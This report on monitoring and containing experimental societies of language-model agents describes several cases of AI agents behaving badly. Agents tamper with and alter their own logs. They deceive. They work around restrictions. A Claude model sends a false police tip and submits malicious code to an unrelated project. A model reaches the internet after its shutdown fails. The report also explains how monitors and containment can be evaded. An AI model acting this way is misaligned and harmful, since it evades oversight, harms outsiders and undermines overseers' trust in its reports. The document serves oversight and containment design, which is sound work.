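In the mixed town of Emergence World, the two Claude agents took 8,168 actions in 15 days, or about 272 each per day. At that rate, 1,000 agents would take about 272,000 actions a day. Reading a day's actions at ten seconds each would take about 756 hours, or about 94 people working eight-hour shifts.

The number of people needed depends on how active the agents are. Kade was less than half as active in the Claude town, and at that pace 42 people would be enough. Small experiments are much easier to read. One person could read all 70,489 actions from the five towns in about five working weeks.

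A person can read an action in ten seconds but often needs longer to understand it. A payment of one credit could be a gift, a bribe or one side of a deal the two agents made last week. Among 1,000 agents, there are 499,500 pairs that might have such a history.

People also get worse at reviewing as the volume grows. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who come to trust the system, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge them. They recommend capping each reviewer's workload and leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. Leaving those actions to rules works less well in a society, where individually harmless actions can add up to harm, as when sellers match one another's public prices. Reid and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is a good test, but it covers only the kinds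 of error somebody thought to plant.

Wijk and colleagues had more material than they could read when they investigated the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that had shared notes in July 2026. The three investigators had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, plus about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Even if every transcript had been only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

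The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary didn't make clear that the conduct it described was malicious and deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that their AI analysts had lied to them, since other copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. They also found that some agents had altered small parts of their own transcripts. These alterations were obvious, but they might have missed subtler ones.

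The investigators say they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI help. In practice, then, most of a large society's record will go unread unless the reading is automated.

### How reliable is an automated reader?

To test how far an automated reader could be trusted, Akkil and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, review all 70,489 actions in batches of 50 and flag misconduct. They checked every deception flag against the credit ledger and the towns' other records. None of the 29 deception flags in the Claude town was a false alarm, though 11 concerned declared experiments. The GPT-5-mini town had no deception flags, and those in the other three towns were much less reliable.

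| Town | Confirmed | False | Impossible to check | All deception flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 21 | 14 | 17 | 52 |

Only 40% of these flags held up, although the model raised 14 false alarms in the 70,489 actions it read, or about one in 5,000. It flagged only 81 actions for deception in all five towns, and when misconduct is that rare, even a few false alarms make up a large share of the flags.

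Some of the false alarms were true reports of crimes. In the Gemini town, an agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. Both crimes were in the logs, but the model flagged the complaint as fabricated. Its input contained the complaint and at most 49 other actions, and it had no access to the ledger, so it probably had no record of the theft or the fire. Without that record, the complaint was a dramatic, unsupported accusation, and the model's instructions listed fabricated evidence as a form of deception. An operator who automatically penalised flagged agents would have punished this one for a true report, and agents that remember such a penalty might stop reporting crimes.

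Other false alarms were offers to buy votes, which are misconduct but not lies. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes, but across all the towns the records confirmed only two bought votes and no completed bribes. Anyone who read the messages without checking the ledger would have greatly overestimated how corrupt the towns were.

The audit can't show how many lies the model missed, because it covered only the actions that the model had flagged. The software cut entries off at 300 characters, so a lie past that point would have gone unread. Nine times, a request to the model failed and the software counted the whole batch as innocent. Some lies also leave nothing to check. For example, agents sometimes boasted of having rewritten the ledger, which no tool allowed them to do.

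### Would a warning come in time?

Operators could skip most of the reading if a few early measurements showed where a society was heading. Akkil and colleagues report that the towns' crime totals diverged within the first week and that each town's outcome was largely fixed by then. They conclude that early prediction looks achievable. But the Grok town was dead in about four days, so a forecast at the end of the week would have come about three days too late. In an earlier blog post, they had warned that agent societies reach sudden tipping points and that monitoring and intervening may be too slow.

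The experiment gives little support to either view. The researchers compared the towns after they knew how each had ended, and they didn't try to predict a new run. Misconduct in the first week would also have been a poor predictor of survival. By the end of day seven, the automated reader had flagged 249 actions of all kinds in the Gemini town, which kept all its agents, 127 in the mixed town, which lost seven, and 23 in the GPT-5-mini town, which lost everyone. The Claude town had a clean first week, but its agents lied later. The Gemini town's crime total rose in nearly a straight line for 15 days, which doesn't fit the idea of a tipping point.

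Ecologists have looked for a more general warning sign. In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose a disturbance shrinks each day to a fraction a of its size the day before. It halves in one day if a is 0.5, takes about six and a half days to halve if a is 0.9, and never fades if a reaches 1. Observers can estimate a from autocorrelation, which measures how closely each measurement resembles the previous one. *Human Values Matter* (2026) applies this method to the population of simulated communities of language-model agents to test whether the agents' values move a community closer to a sudden change.

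The method has a mixed record in nature. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found no usable warning of collapse in honey bee colonies. It cites earlier work on false alarms about sea ice and on random shifts that come without warning. Short-lived societies also supply few measurements. With n measurements, the error in the estimate of a is very roughly 1/√n. Four daily readings from the Grok town would leave an error of about 0.5, which is too large to be useful, while 96 hourly readings would reduce it to about 0.1. A single event can also change an agent without a slow build-up, as one undeserved high rating did to the customer-service agent described earlier.

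A useful warning signal would have to leave people enough time to act, work on runs that its designers had not seen, and raise very few false alarms. Suppose that one week in 50 comes just before a collapse, and that the alarm goes off in 90% of those weeks and in 10% of ordinary ones. Only about 16% of the alarms would be correct, so people would soon learn to ignore them.

The best signals measure the harm itself, or something close to it. In Emergence World, the software tracked how much energy each agent had left. An alert for any agent with low energy and unspent credits would have caught the problem in the Grok town without any theory of tipping points. A gradual change in what agents consider acceptable is harder to catch because nothing measures it as directly.

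### Do agents invent private languages?

Monitoring also depends on people being able to read what agents write. In a manifesto posted on Moltbook, one agent called English wasteful and proposed a language of 256 symbols, such as Δ for transformation and ⊕ for creation. Other agents replied with improvements. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* argues from this that agents had begun to abandon human language, and it treats the result as a new standard that shut people out. The paper doesn't measure how often agents later used the symbols, so this is only evidence that a language was proposed. The language also wasn't secret, since its inventor explained it on a public website.

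Models can develop compressed codes when researchers ask for them. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to invent words for describing pictures to each other, and the models produced efficient codes that outsiders found hard to interpret. The experiment in *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) favoured notations that led to correct answers in few tokens. The surviving notations replaced ordinary prose with short symbols and tags, many of them adapted from human mathematics and abbreviations. Neither experiment shows agents developing such codes unasked, but companies pay for models by the token, so they also have a reason to reward brevity.

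The OpenAI agents developed conventions and used them at scale. They began their messages with "zz" because the tool that listed messages sorted them in reverse alphabetical order, which put theirs at the top. They wrote HOLD or VETO to manage things they shared, and they called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer in a way they thought would disqualify it.

All of this was in abbreviated English, but the investigators still needed a lot of context to follow it. At first, they thought PHASEONE was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They did not learn until their third visit that it was the name of an agent who had organised much of the work.

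A group's habits can also change while its vocabulary stays the same. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), coding agents with separate tasks and deadlines had to negotiate for time on one shared machine. They kept memories from one task to the next. Across eight models and more than 1,500 task records, agents formed lasting rules about favours and debts, mainly when they ran on recent models. One agent kept an old bargain to its own disadvantage because "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Some agents formed coalitions that favoured a partner over others with similar needs. The agents' wording didn't change as their behaviour drifted, so a monitor that looked for unusual words would have missed the drift. Records of who got the machine, and when, would reveal more.

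The hardest channels to read are ones that developers build on purpose. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes systems in which agents send each other numbers from inside the model instead of text. These numbers carry more information than text, but a third party can't read them. An operator who wants a readable society can leave such channels out. Reid and colleagues also suggest using software to reword messages between agents, which removes many but not all hidden signals. They advise against training agents on a monitor's scores, since that would reward agents for evading the monitor.

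### When agents think someone is testing them

Even if people can read everything, agents may act differently when they suspect a test. In their blog post, Akkil and colleagues say that agents in Emergence World recognised the limits of the simulation and the existence of other worlds. But the agents already had much of this information. At the start of every prompt, each agent was told that it was an AI in Emergence World, told which model it ran on, and promised secrets to uncover "in Emergence World and beyond". The experiment can't show how the same agents would have treated residents they believed to be real people.

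The OpenAI incident gives clearer evidence that beliefs about being judged affect what agents do. The agents wrongly thought an automated scorer would read the record of their actions to check how they had reached their answers. This belief didn't make them follow the rules, and at least 20% of those in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the record. Yet they discussed this openly in their reasoning text, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. The investigators learned a great deal from that text, and they might have learned much less if the agents had expected a judge to read it too.

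In a society, one agent's suspicion that it is being tested can spread to the others. When the Claude agent Doug warned Mira that a researcher was testing them both, the warning made them safer. But a similar warning in a shared memory could lead every later agent to behave as if it were being watched. If agents remarked that their world looks like a test in only one of every 10,000 actions, 1,000 agents as busy as those in the mixed town would do so about 27 times a day. If even one of those remarks were saved as a lasting note, the other agents could read it.

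Both good and bad behaviour are harder to interpret when an agent suspects it is in a test. The agent may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may rob a neighbour because it thinks the neighbour isn't real. Comparing agents that voice suspicion with those that don't helps only a little, since an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Measuring the whole population

Some patterns don't show up in any one agent's logs, however carefully people read them. For example, the groups that Flint and colleagues simulated sometimes reversed their members' preferences. City St George's, a London university, compares this to a traffic jam, which nobody can understand by studying one car.

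Tracking only the average post can hide how varied a society's writing is. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* converts each Moltbook post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that software can score how similar two posts are. Once the site had grown, the average post hardly changed from one day to the next, with a similarity close to the maximum of 1. But individual posts had little in common, and agents kept taking up new phrases and dropping old ones.

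The steady average is also less informative than it looks. Suppose that any two posts have a similarity of only ρ = 0.1, and that agents write N posts a day. The similarity between two days' averages is then about

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N),

which comes to 0.85 for 50 posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. The average therefore looks steadier as a site grows, even if no agent changes its habits. It would also barely move if a small group took up a dangerous belief.

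Akkil and colleagues measure variety in relationships with Simpson's index, the chance that two relationships picked at random are of different types. If pᵢ is the share of relationships that belong to type i, the index is 1 − Σpᵢ². They suggest that a score above 0.75 shows an even mix. The Claude town scored 0.65 and the mixed town 0.81, but seven of the mixed town's ten agents died. Their measure of conformity counts a town as healthy when 55–85% of its votes are in favour, but the Gemini town met that standard while its agents committed 683 crimes. A sudden change in such a measure is a good reason to read the logs, but meeting a fixed threshold is weak evidence that a society is safe.

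Tracking how a phrase or belief spreads is more directly useful, as long as observers don't mistake repetition for belief. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) attributes much of the talk on Moltbook to identity files, instructions and other text in each agent's prompt. In an experiment in *Got a Secret?* (2026), an agent that had seen posts treating disclosure as normal revealed sensitive details in 27 of its 29 messages. Having those posts in its prompt was enough to cause this, even if the agent hadn't adopted a norm of disclosure.

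To find out whether an agent is disclosing only because of the posts in its prompt, an operator can copy the agent, remove the posts from the copy's prompt, and watch what the copy does. If the copy stops disclosing, deleting the posts should solve the problem. If it continues, the habit has probably spread to the agent's memory, which the operator would also have to clean up.

Measuring how a phrase spreads also requires comparing agents who read it with agents who didn't. Suppose that 30% of the agents who read a phrase use it the next day, but so do 25% of those who never saw it. Reading the phrase then accounts for at most about 5 percentage points, and perhaps for none if the feed showed it mainly to agents already interested in the subject. The operator can settle this by hiding the phrase from a randomly chosen half of the agents, which people who study rumours in human towns can rarely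 do.

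## What would it take to contain such an experiment?

Monitoring can miss a problem or catch it too late, so an operator also needs limits that work when nobody is watching. Containment means limiting what a society can reach or affect, and what may leave it. The operator has to decide what the agents can reach, which actions they can take, how their memory works, who can stop the run, and what happens to the results.

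These decisions are easiest when one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop all of them. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation loses this power once its agents interact with agents that belong to others. A contained experiment should therefore exclude outside agents.

Incidents in 2026 showed several laboratories how well their containment worked. These incidents happened in security tests, training and internal use, not in open-ended societies. The agents had assigned tasks and sometimes fewer safeguards than usual, so their rates of misconduct are weak evidence of how agents would behave in a simulated town. The lessons about networks and stop buttons apply better, because a network boundary works the same way whatever the agents behind it are doing.

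### What can the agents reach?

Cutting agents off from the live internet protects outsiders more than any other step, because it closes the most direct way for a society to affect them.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. No harm resulted, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that the agents' conduct was discovered only when the project's human maintainer refused the code. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that, in later replays of the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Training seems to have helped more. In Anthropic's replays, newer Claude models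 began the attack 0–13% of the time, compared with 83% for the model in the incident. Even 13% is far too high for an operator to rely on the model not to attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

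*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web. Agents in an AI society could use a stored copy too, which would let them look things up but not post, buy or email anything.

The main drawback of containment is that it makes the experiment less realistic. Akkil and colleagues gave their towns live news and internet access because deployed agents also have to deal with unplanned events. They add that an operator can switch these feeds off to repeat a run under identical conditions. For research on how a culture forms, being able to repeat a run is usually worth the loss of realism. An experimenter who wants surprises can record a month of news and play it back to every copy of the society.

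Isolation is also expensive to build and can fail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" after the July incident in which about 1,200 of the company's agents shared notes. OpenAI redesigned its network so that compromising one program or service would not be enough to open a route to the internet, but in September a research model still gained limited internet access.

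OpenAI now has its strongest models attack its containment to find weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the weaknesses they found include ways to communicate between tasks that the company had meant to isolate. In an AI society, a similar weakness could connect groups of agents that the experimenter believes are separate.

A university group can't match OpenAI's security budget, but it can limit the damage a breach would do. It can use a less capable model and keep anything worth taking, such as passwords, payment details or personal data, off the machines.

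### Runtime gates and written rules

A written rule is text that an agent may or may not follow. A runtime gate is a software check that blocks an action whatever the agent says or decides. Emergence World had both. Its ban on crime was only a written rule, and agents broke it hundreds of times. Voting had a runtime gate, which accepted votes only from agents at the town hall.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (November 2026) is the most detailed comparison of gates with other ways of enforcing rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their rebuilt town 79 times across four studies and fixed their hypotheses before each study's main runs. They used only Grok agents, as the hardest case. In the second study, they ran the town five times under each of four arrangements, with each run lasting three simulated days.

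| What happened when an agent attempted a crime | Crimes, all agents | Crimes, without Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| The crime went ahead and nobody enforced the rules | 191 | 39 |
| It went ahead, and a report from a victim or witness sometimes led to punishment | 267 | 18 |
| It went ahead, and a signed record could prove any true report | 260 | 9 |
| The software refused the action | 0 | 0 |

The zero was guaranteed because the software refused every crime tool. Punishment did not reduce the total number of crimes, although agents other than Anchor, the character instructed to create conflict, committed fewer. Agents could report a crime only at the police station, and few went there. Agents reported 16% of crimes under the second arrangement and 4% under the third.

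The third study let agents report crimes from anywhere, to give punishment a better chance of working, and they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses, and total crimes were lower with the record (118 against 154). But a punished agent typically committed another crime within one simulated hour, and Anchor kept committing crimes despite receiving 54 of the 57 punishments. Some agents also attacked those that had reported them.

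Agents in that town still gained Influence on average by committing crimes. Intimidation earned 80 points, and a proven report took 210 from the offender. With a third of crimes reported and nearly every report proven, the expected penalty was about 70 points. Agents would have had to report more than about 38% of crimes (80/210) for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. Even that might not have stopped Anchor, which treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty in its reasoning.

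The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform. When the host was honest, an ordinary central gate and a shared record that each organisation checked for itself both prevented every crime. When the host cheated, the central gate let through 71 crimes by the host's own agents, and the host upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. The shared record blocked all of these crimes and false accusations.

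A laboratory that runs every agent itself is like the honest host, so an ordinary gate should be enough. This is also the finding least likely to reflect the team's self-interest, since the team designed the shared record, not the ordinary gate. A shared record is useful when several laboratories run a society together, or when outsiders need to know that the operator hasn't edited the logs.

### What gates cost and what they miss

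Removing a dangerous tool makes it harder to learn whether agents would have used it, which is what Akkil and colleagues wanted to find out. A gate that logs refused attempts can recover some of that information. Hyland-Wood's team logged 341 refused attempts in 18 runs that used the shared record as a gate. But a blocked attempt doesn't lead to retaliation, so the log can't show how a feud would have developed.

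Gates can also make agents less useful. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed only 4 of 39 tools, all four for committing crimes, and did not measure how much this limited honest agents. They cite CaMeL, a system that restricts what a single agent can do. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of a set of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

A gate stops only the actions that somebody thought to list. In one run that capped the number of each crime, agents reached the cap on intimidation and switched to punching. A gate also can't judge what a permitted message means, so agents can still insult, mislead or persuade one another. Harmful beliefs spread mainly through permitted messages, so gates limit what agents do about those beliefs more than they limit their spread.

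The list of actions can also grow during a run. Agents in Emergence World could write new tools, and once a vote approved one, the software offered it to the whole town. In a contained experiment, a person should inspect each new tool before agents can use it, and review any vote with permanent effects before it is carried out. If agents can run their own code, the gate has to limit what the code can reach, because nobody can list everything it might do. Hyland-Wood's agents had no means of attacking the gate, so these results can't show how well it would withstand an attack.

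### How should memory work?

While the weights stay fixed, an experimenter can limit value drift by dividing the agents' memory, clearing it, or keeping earlier copies.

Redwood Research suggests giving agents several independent memory stores, so that a bad note reaches only some of them. Agents then can't learn from other groups' experience. If agents in different groups can message one another, they can still pass on the contents of a bad note, so each group also needs its own separate world.

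Periodic resets limit how far a habit can spread. In the earlier example, 1% of agents began with a habit whose odds grew by 10% every hour, and half the society had it after two days. If the operator restored the original memory every 24 hours, the habit would never spread beyond about 9% of agents. But agents that lose their memories every day can't develop a lasting culture, which defeats the purpose of a long run. A better use of resets is to clear one group's memory and leave the others alone. If the habit returns in that group, the cause is probably the model or the setting, and deleting notes won't get rid of it.

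Redwood Research also recommends storing memory as readable text, though it warns that agents might hide meanings in ordinary-looking sentences and that less readable forms of memory may work better. Its most practical idea is a monitor that runs on the same model but never sees the society's memory, so it can't pick up values from it. The monitor may miss the significance of what it reads because it lacks context, so a person still has to investigate what it flags. Asking the agents whether their memory looks healthy is easier but less reliable, since an agent that has adopted a value from that memory may see nothing to report.

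A saved state is a complete copy of the agents' memories, messages, files and world at one moment. An operator can restore it to return to a time before a problem began, provided the copy is old enough. If a bad habit starts on day 9 and somebody notices it on day 14, restoring a copy from day 13 will bring the habit back too. Text takes up little space, so an operator can keep every copy.

Saved states are also useful for testing safeguards. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a long-running model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system in place. The system caught considerably more of the misconduct, and everything it missed was low severity.

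A restored society won't repeat its history exactly, because the model's choices vary even from the same starting point. Restoring it faithfully also requires the same model. The Grok model in the original Emergence World is no longer available, so even a perfect copy of that town would have to run on a different one. An experimenter can avoid this problem by using a model with public weights and storing them with the saved state. Restoring a saved state also doesn't reverse effects outside the simulation, such as an email that has already been sent.

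### Who can stop the run, and how quickly?

OpenAI's September incident shows that detecting a problem doesn't ensure that it will be stopped. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

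In November, OpenAI described a central system for halting research jobs. Its *Control Room* puts the delay at no more than 35 seconds from the decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains how the system works. Each job needs permission whenever it requests output from a model. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the software refuses the job's next request. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns.

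That last feature is the most worth copying because a failure of the stop button stops the agents instead of silently leaving them running. The drawback is that an ordinary fault halts everyone's work.

To pause a society, the operator must be able to shut down the machines as well as refuse the agents' requests, because refusing requests doesn't end ordinary programs that an agent has already started, such as the background job with no end date in *Agents of Chaos*. The operator also has to stop the world's clock. Agents in Emergence World lost energy constantly, so a long pause with the clock still running would have killed them.

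For most purposes, 35 seconds is fast enough, and most of the delay that matters comes before anyone presses the button. If 100 agents were as active as the Claude agents in the mixed town, at about 272 actions a day each, together they would take about 11 actions in 35 seconds and about 2,800 in two and a half hours.

OpenAI adopted a rule in August that shortens this delay. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas many organisations would let it continue until somebody proved there was a problem. By November, the company was pausing work automatically whenever a model reached the internet.

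### Stop rules and stages

A team that has spent three weeks and most of its budget on a run has a strong incentive to explain away a warning. Writing the stop rules before the run begins makes this harder. In a related proposal, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company says it is still working towards full safety cases of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

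A team can loosen a rule it fixed in advance when the rule gets in the way of a result. Hyland-Wood and colleagues set a spending limit of $10 per run in their third study. When one run reached it at hour 43 of 48, they raised the limit to $14 and reran that case and two others. They disclosed the change, and it did no harm, but somebody outside the team should have to approve a change like this to a safety rule. Fixed rules also can't cover a problem nobody imagined, so the person on duty needs the power to stop a run without citing a rule.

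Growing a society in stages limits the damage from early mistakes. The team begins with a few agents for a few days and adds more only if nothing has gone wrong. In August, OpenAI similarly kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

Running the experiment in stages takes time, and passing one stage is limited evidence about the next. In the naming games, small groups often settled on different words than large groups did. A short stage can also miss misconduct that starts late, as it did in Emergence World's Claude town.

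### What may leave afterwards?

At the end of a run, the experimenter has transcripts, code that the agents wrote, and agents with a month of memories. The agents are the easiest to deal with. The experimenter can archive them and start any new project with fresh ones, though this loses whatever useful skills the old agents had written down.

Transcripts are harder to contain because publishing them is useful. Emergence AI and Hyland-Wood's team both put their logs online, and outsiders could check the popular story of Claude agents learning crime from their neighbours only because those logs were public. Both releases have licences that forbid commercial use, but web crawlers can still collect the text, so the licences work only if the developers who receive it respect them.

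An experimenter can reduce the chance that transcripts end up in training data by giving them only to people who ask. Each file can also include a unique string of characters so that developers can find and exclude it. Neither method is complete, since a news article that quotes a transcript will probably leave the string out. Restricting access also means fewer people check the work. In the experiment by Brach and colleagues, training on Moltbook posts did about as much damage as training on Reddit posts, so restricting every routine log would be excessive. Stricter limits make sense for notes that have changed how later agents behave, and for anything that explains how to get past a safeguard.

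A company that builds its own models has to guard against training them directly on the society's writing. Redwood Research describes developers who might retrain a model every few days on recent conversations and code. If the society's writing is included in that training, it changes the weights, and clearing the agents' memory won't undo that. The company would have to exclude the transcripts from the start or keep a copy of the weights from before the run.

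### Can people correct a sealed society?

Sealing a society off prevents it from harming outsiders, but also from asking them for help. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* failed to prove that isolation makes decline inevitable, but there are still practical reasons to let people intervene. Agents meet situations that their developers didn't foresee, and in Anthropic's turf war, the truces that best respected the users came from agents that stopped and asked a person to step in.

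Agents may use any exchange of questions and answers to try to influence the people they talk to, as Mira did with the people watching Emergence World. Supervisors can also spread ideas unintentionally. A reader of Redwood Research's essay asked whether people might act as long-term memory between sessions. A supervisor who hears a clever argument in one town and repeats it in another would defeat the purpose of separate memory stores.

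The operator can limit how much information agents can send out. Hyland-Wood and colleagues observe that a form prevents secrets from leaking only if its fields have no room for them, as when each field offers a short list of fixed choices. Suppose agents can send supervisors any of eight set messages, such as "two instructions conflict". Each message carries three bits of information, so 50 messages a day for 30 days would carry 4,500 bits, or about 560 characters of ordinary text. That is too little for much persuasion but more than enough to leak a password.

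A fixed list of messages can't describe a problem nobody expected, so agents will sometimes need to write freely. The person who reads those messages should work with only one group of agents and have no power to loosen the limits. Corrections can go back at set times, perhaps once a day. Akkil and colleagues object to constant human oversight because it slows agents to human speed. A daily review avoids most of that delay, but it also gives a problem up to a day to grow.

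Correction also changes the experiment, because if people keep steering a society, its final state is little evidence of what it would have become on its own. It is best to correct some groups and leave others uncorrected, which would also provide the comparison that *The Devil Behind Moltbook* lacked.

Outside experts can examine the record on site, so it doesn't have to be released. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, and that the arrangement would include a secure on-site environment. This approach suits a sealed society well, but only a few people can take part.

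### A plan for 100 agents over 30 days

The following plan is an illustration. Nobody has tested it, and the thresholds are reasonable guesses rather than established standards.

The agents run on a model with public weights, stored with the experiment. They have a saved copy of part of the web and no live connection. The software contains no tools for contacting anyone outside, and a person inspects any tool the agents write.

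For the first 20 days, the agents live in four separate towns of 25, each with its own memory. This separation reduces the number of pairs that can influence each other directly from 4,950 to 1,200, and shows whether a habit appears in every town or only one. People correct two of the towns once a day and leave the other two alone unless a stop rule applies.

| Stage | Arrangement | What must be true before the next stage |
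|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal, 3 days | 10 agents, with staged violations | Every practice stop works within a minute, and monitors catch the staged violations |
| Days 1–12 | Four separate towns of 25 | No breach of the boundary, and no large decline in safe behaviour |
| Days 13–20 | The same four towns | The same, and an outside reviewer agrees to join the towns |
| Days 21–30 | One town of 100 | The run ends on day 30 whatever happens |

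The first full stage lasts 12 days because misconduct in the Claude town did not appear until the tenth day. The software saves the state of every town every six hours, which produces 120 saved points over the run.

Three stop rules apply throughout:

- **Immediate halt.** The software stops all the agents if anything tries to connect to the outside, if the monitor goes down, or if part of the log is missing.
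- **Pause after 30 minutes.** If the monitor flags a plan to affect people outside, or a hidden instruction to later agents, the person on duty pauses the run unless it is clear within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- **Comparison with a fresh copy.** At the end of each stage, and every five days within it, the team copies agents from each town and gives the copies 200 test requests that call for caution. It gives the same requests to agents with empty memories. If a town's share of safe answers is more than 10 percentage points lower, the stage ends. With both shares near 90%, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3 points.

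At the pace assumed earlier, the society takes 27,200 actions a day, and an automated reader goes through all of them. If it raises false alarms about deception as often as the one in Emergence World, there will be five or six a day, which one person can check. Another person reads a random tenth of the actions, which takes about seven and a half hours. That sample has about a 4% chance of missing a pattern that occurs 30 times in a day, but a 90% chance of missing an event that occurs once. The plan therefore relies on the gates and the network boundary, rather than on readers, to prevent harm that takes only one action.

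Computing might be the cheapest part. The most expensive completed runs in Hyland-Wood's third study cost between $10 and $14 each for ten agents over two simulated days, with one turn an hour. At that rate, a hundred agents over 30 simulated days would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,100. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, which would be a few hundred dollars here. Busier agents or a stronger model could multiply these figures. Even so, two full-time readers and someone on call for all 720 hours would probably cost much more than the computing.

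Suppose that on day 16 a reader notices agents in one town marking failed work as finished. The person on duty pauses that town, and the team searches the logs and finds a note from day 9 advising agents to "keep the task board green". The team then starts ten copies of the town from the state saved just after the note appeared, deleting the note from five of them. If the habit develops mainly in the copies that have the note, the team can restart the town from that point with the note deleted. If it develops just as often in the others, the note wasn't the cause, and the team has to change the instructions or the model before continuing.

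## When is such an experiment worth its risk?

Even a well-contained experiment takes money and staff and carries some risk. The people who run one need a good reason to think they will learn something they couldn't learn more safely another way.

### The case for running them

Agents will interact whether or not anyone studies them first. Anthropic expects that exchanges between agents could outnumber exchanges involving people before anyone understands what makes them go well. If people don't learn this "deliberately and early", they will learn it in live systems, where failures affect customers.

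Anthropic doesn't expect better models alone to solve the problem. Human groups depend on institutions such as reputation, and these may not suit agents, since an operator can copy an agent or give it a new purpose at any time. Somebody will have to design institutions that do, and testing them requires a group of agents.

Since people can't review everything a large group of agents does, Akkil and colleagues list alternatives such as software gates, automated reviewers and rules the agents enforce themselves. They call these "individually plausible and collectively untested over long horizons". A simulated town can test them together. It also lets experimenters stage emergencies that no company would stage with its customers, such as a rogue agent, a phishing attack or a sudden shortage, and watch whether the damage spreads and how the other agents recover.

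These arguments support studying how agents interact, but they don't show that this requires long, open-ended runs. Anthropic's own timed experiments lasted twelve hours at most. The company also says the spread of agents is hard to slow, but it isn't a neutral judge of that because it builds and sells them.

### The case for holding back

A safety check on an open-ended society can go out of date. Sheth and colleagues express this in terms of an observer who has watched the society up to day t. The observer estimates the harm h that a later product A might do as

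Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | everything seen up to day t],

and approves of A if the estimate is below some limit ε. An open-ended society's later products are harder for her to predict, so one that passes on day 10 tells her little about those of day 40. Novelty doesn't make the later products harmful, but it does make the early approval less informative. In one reported case, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own personality file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

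Some harm is also hard to undo. The thank-you note that angered Rob Pike, which the programmer Simon Willison traced to AI Village, was one of many. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes AI Village's own account, in which the agents decided to "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers", and Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained. The agents then started designing a system that would ask for consent first. That was the right lesson, but by then the emails had already bothered strangers and could not be unsent.

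These experiments may also advance the abilities they warn about. In biology, gain-of-function research can make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asks whether some AI safety research deserves similar caution, and gives the example of a system that can tell whether it is in real use. The comparison is weak for an experiment that only watches ordinary agents in a sealed world, because no agent gains a new ability. It is stronger when researchers select for the harmful trait, as the *Mind Viruses* team did by evolving ideas to spread, or when they make groups more capable. For example, an attacker could copy the way Anthropic organised agents to search for software flaws.

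Small, safe runs may also fail to predict large ones. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, the share of proposed changes that made it into the program fell as the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, and fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A test with only 10 agents would have overstated how well those two models coordinated in larger groups.

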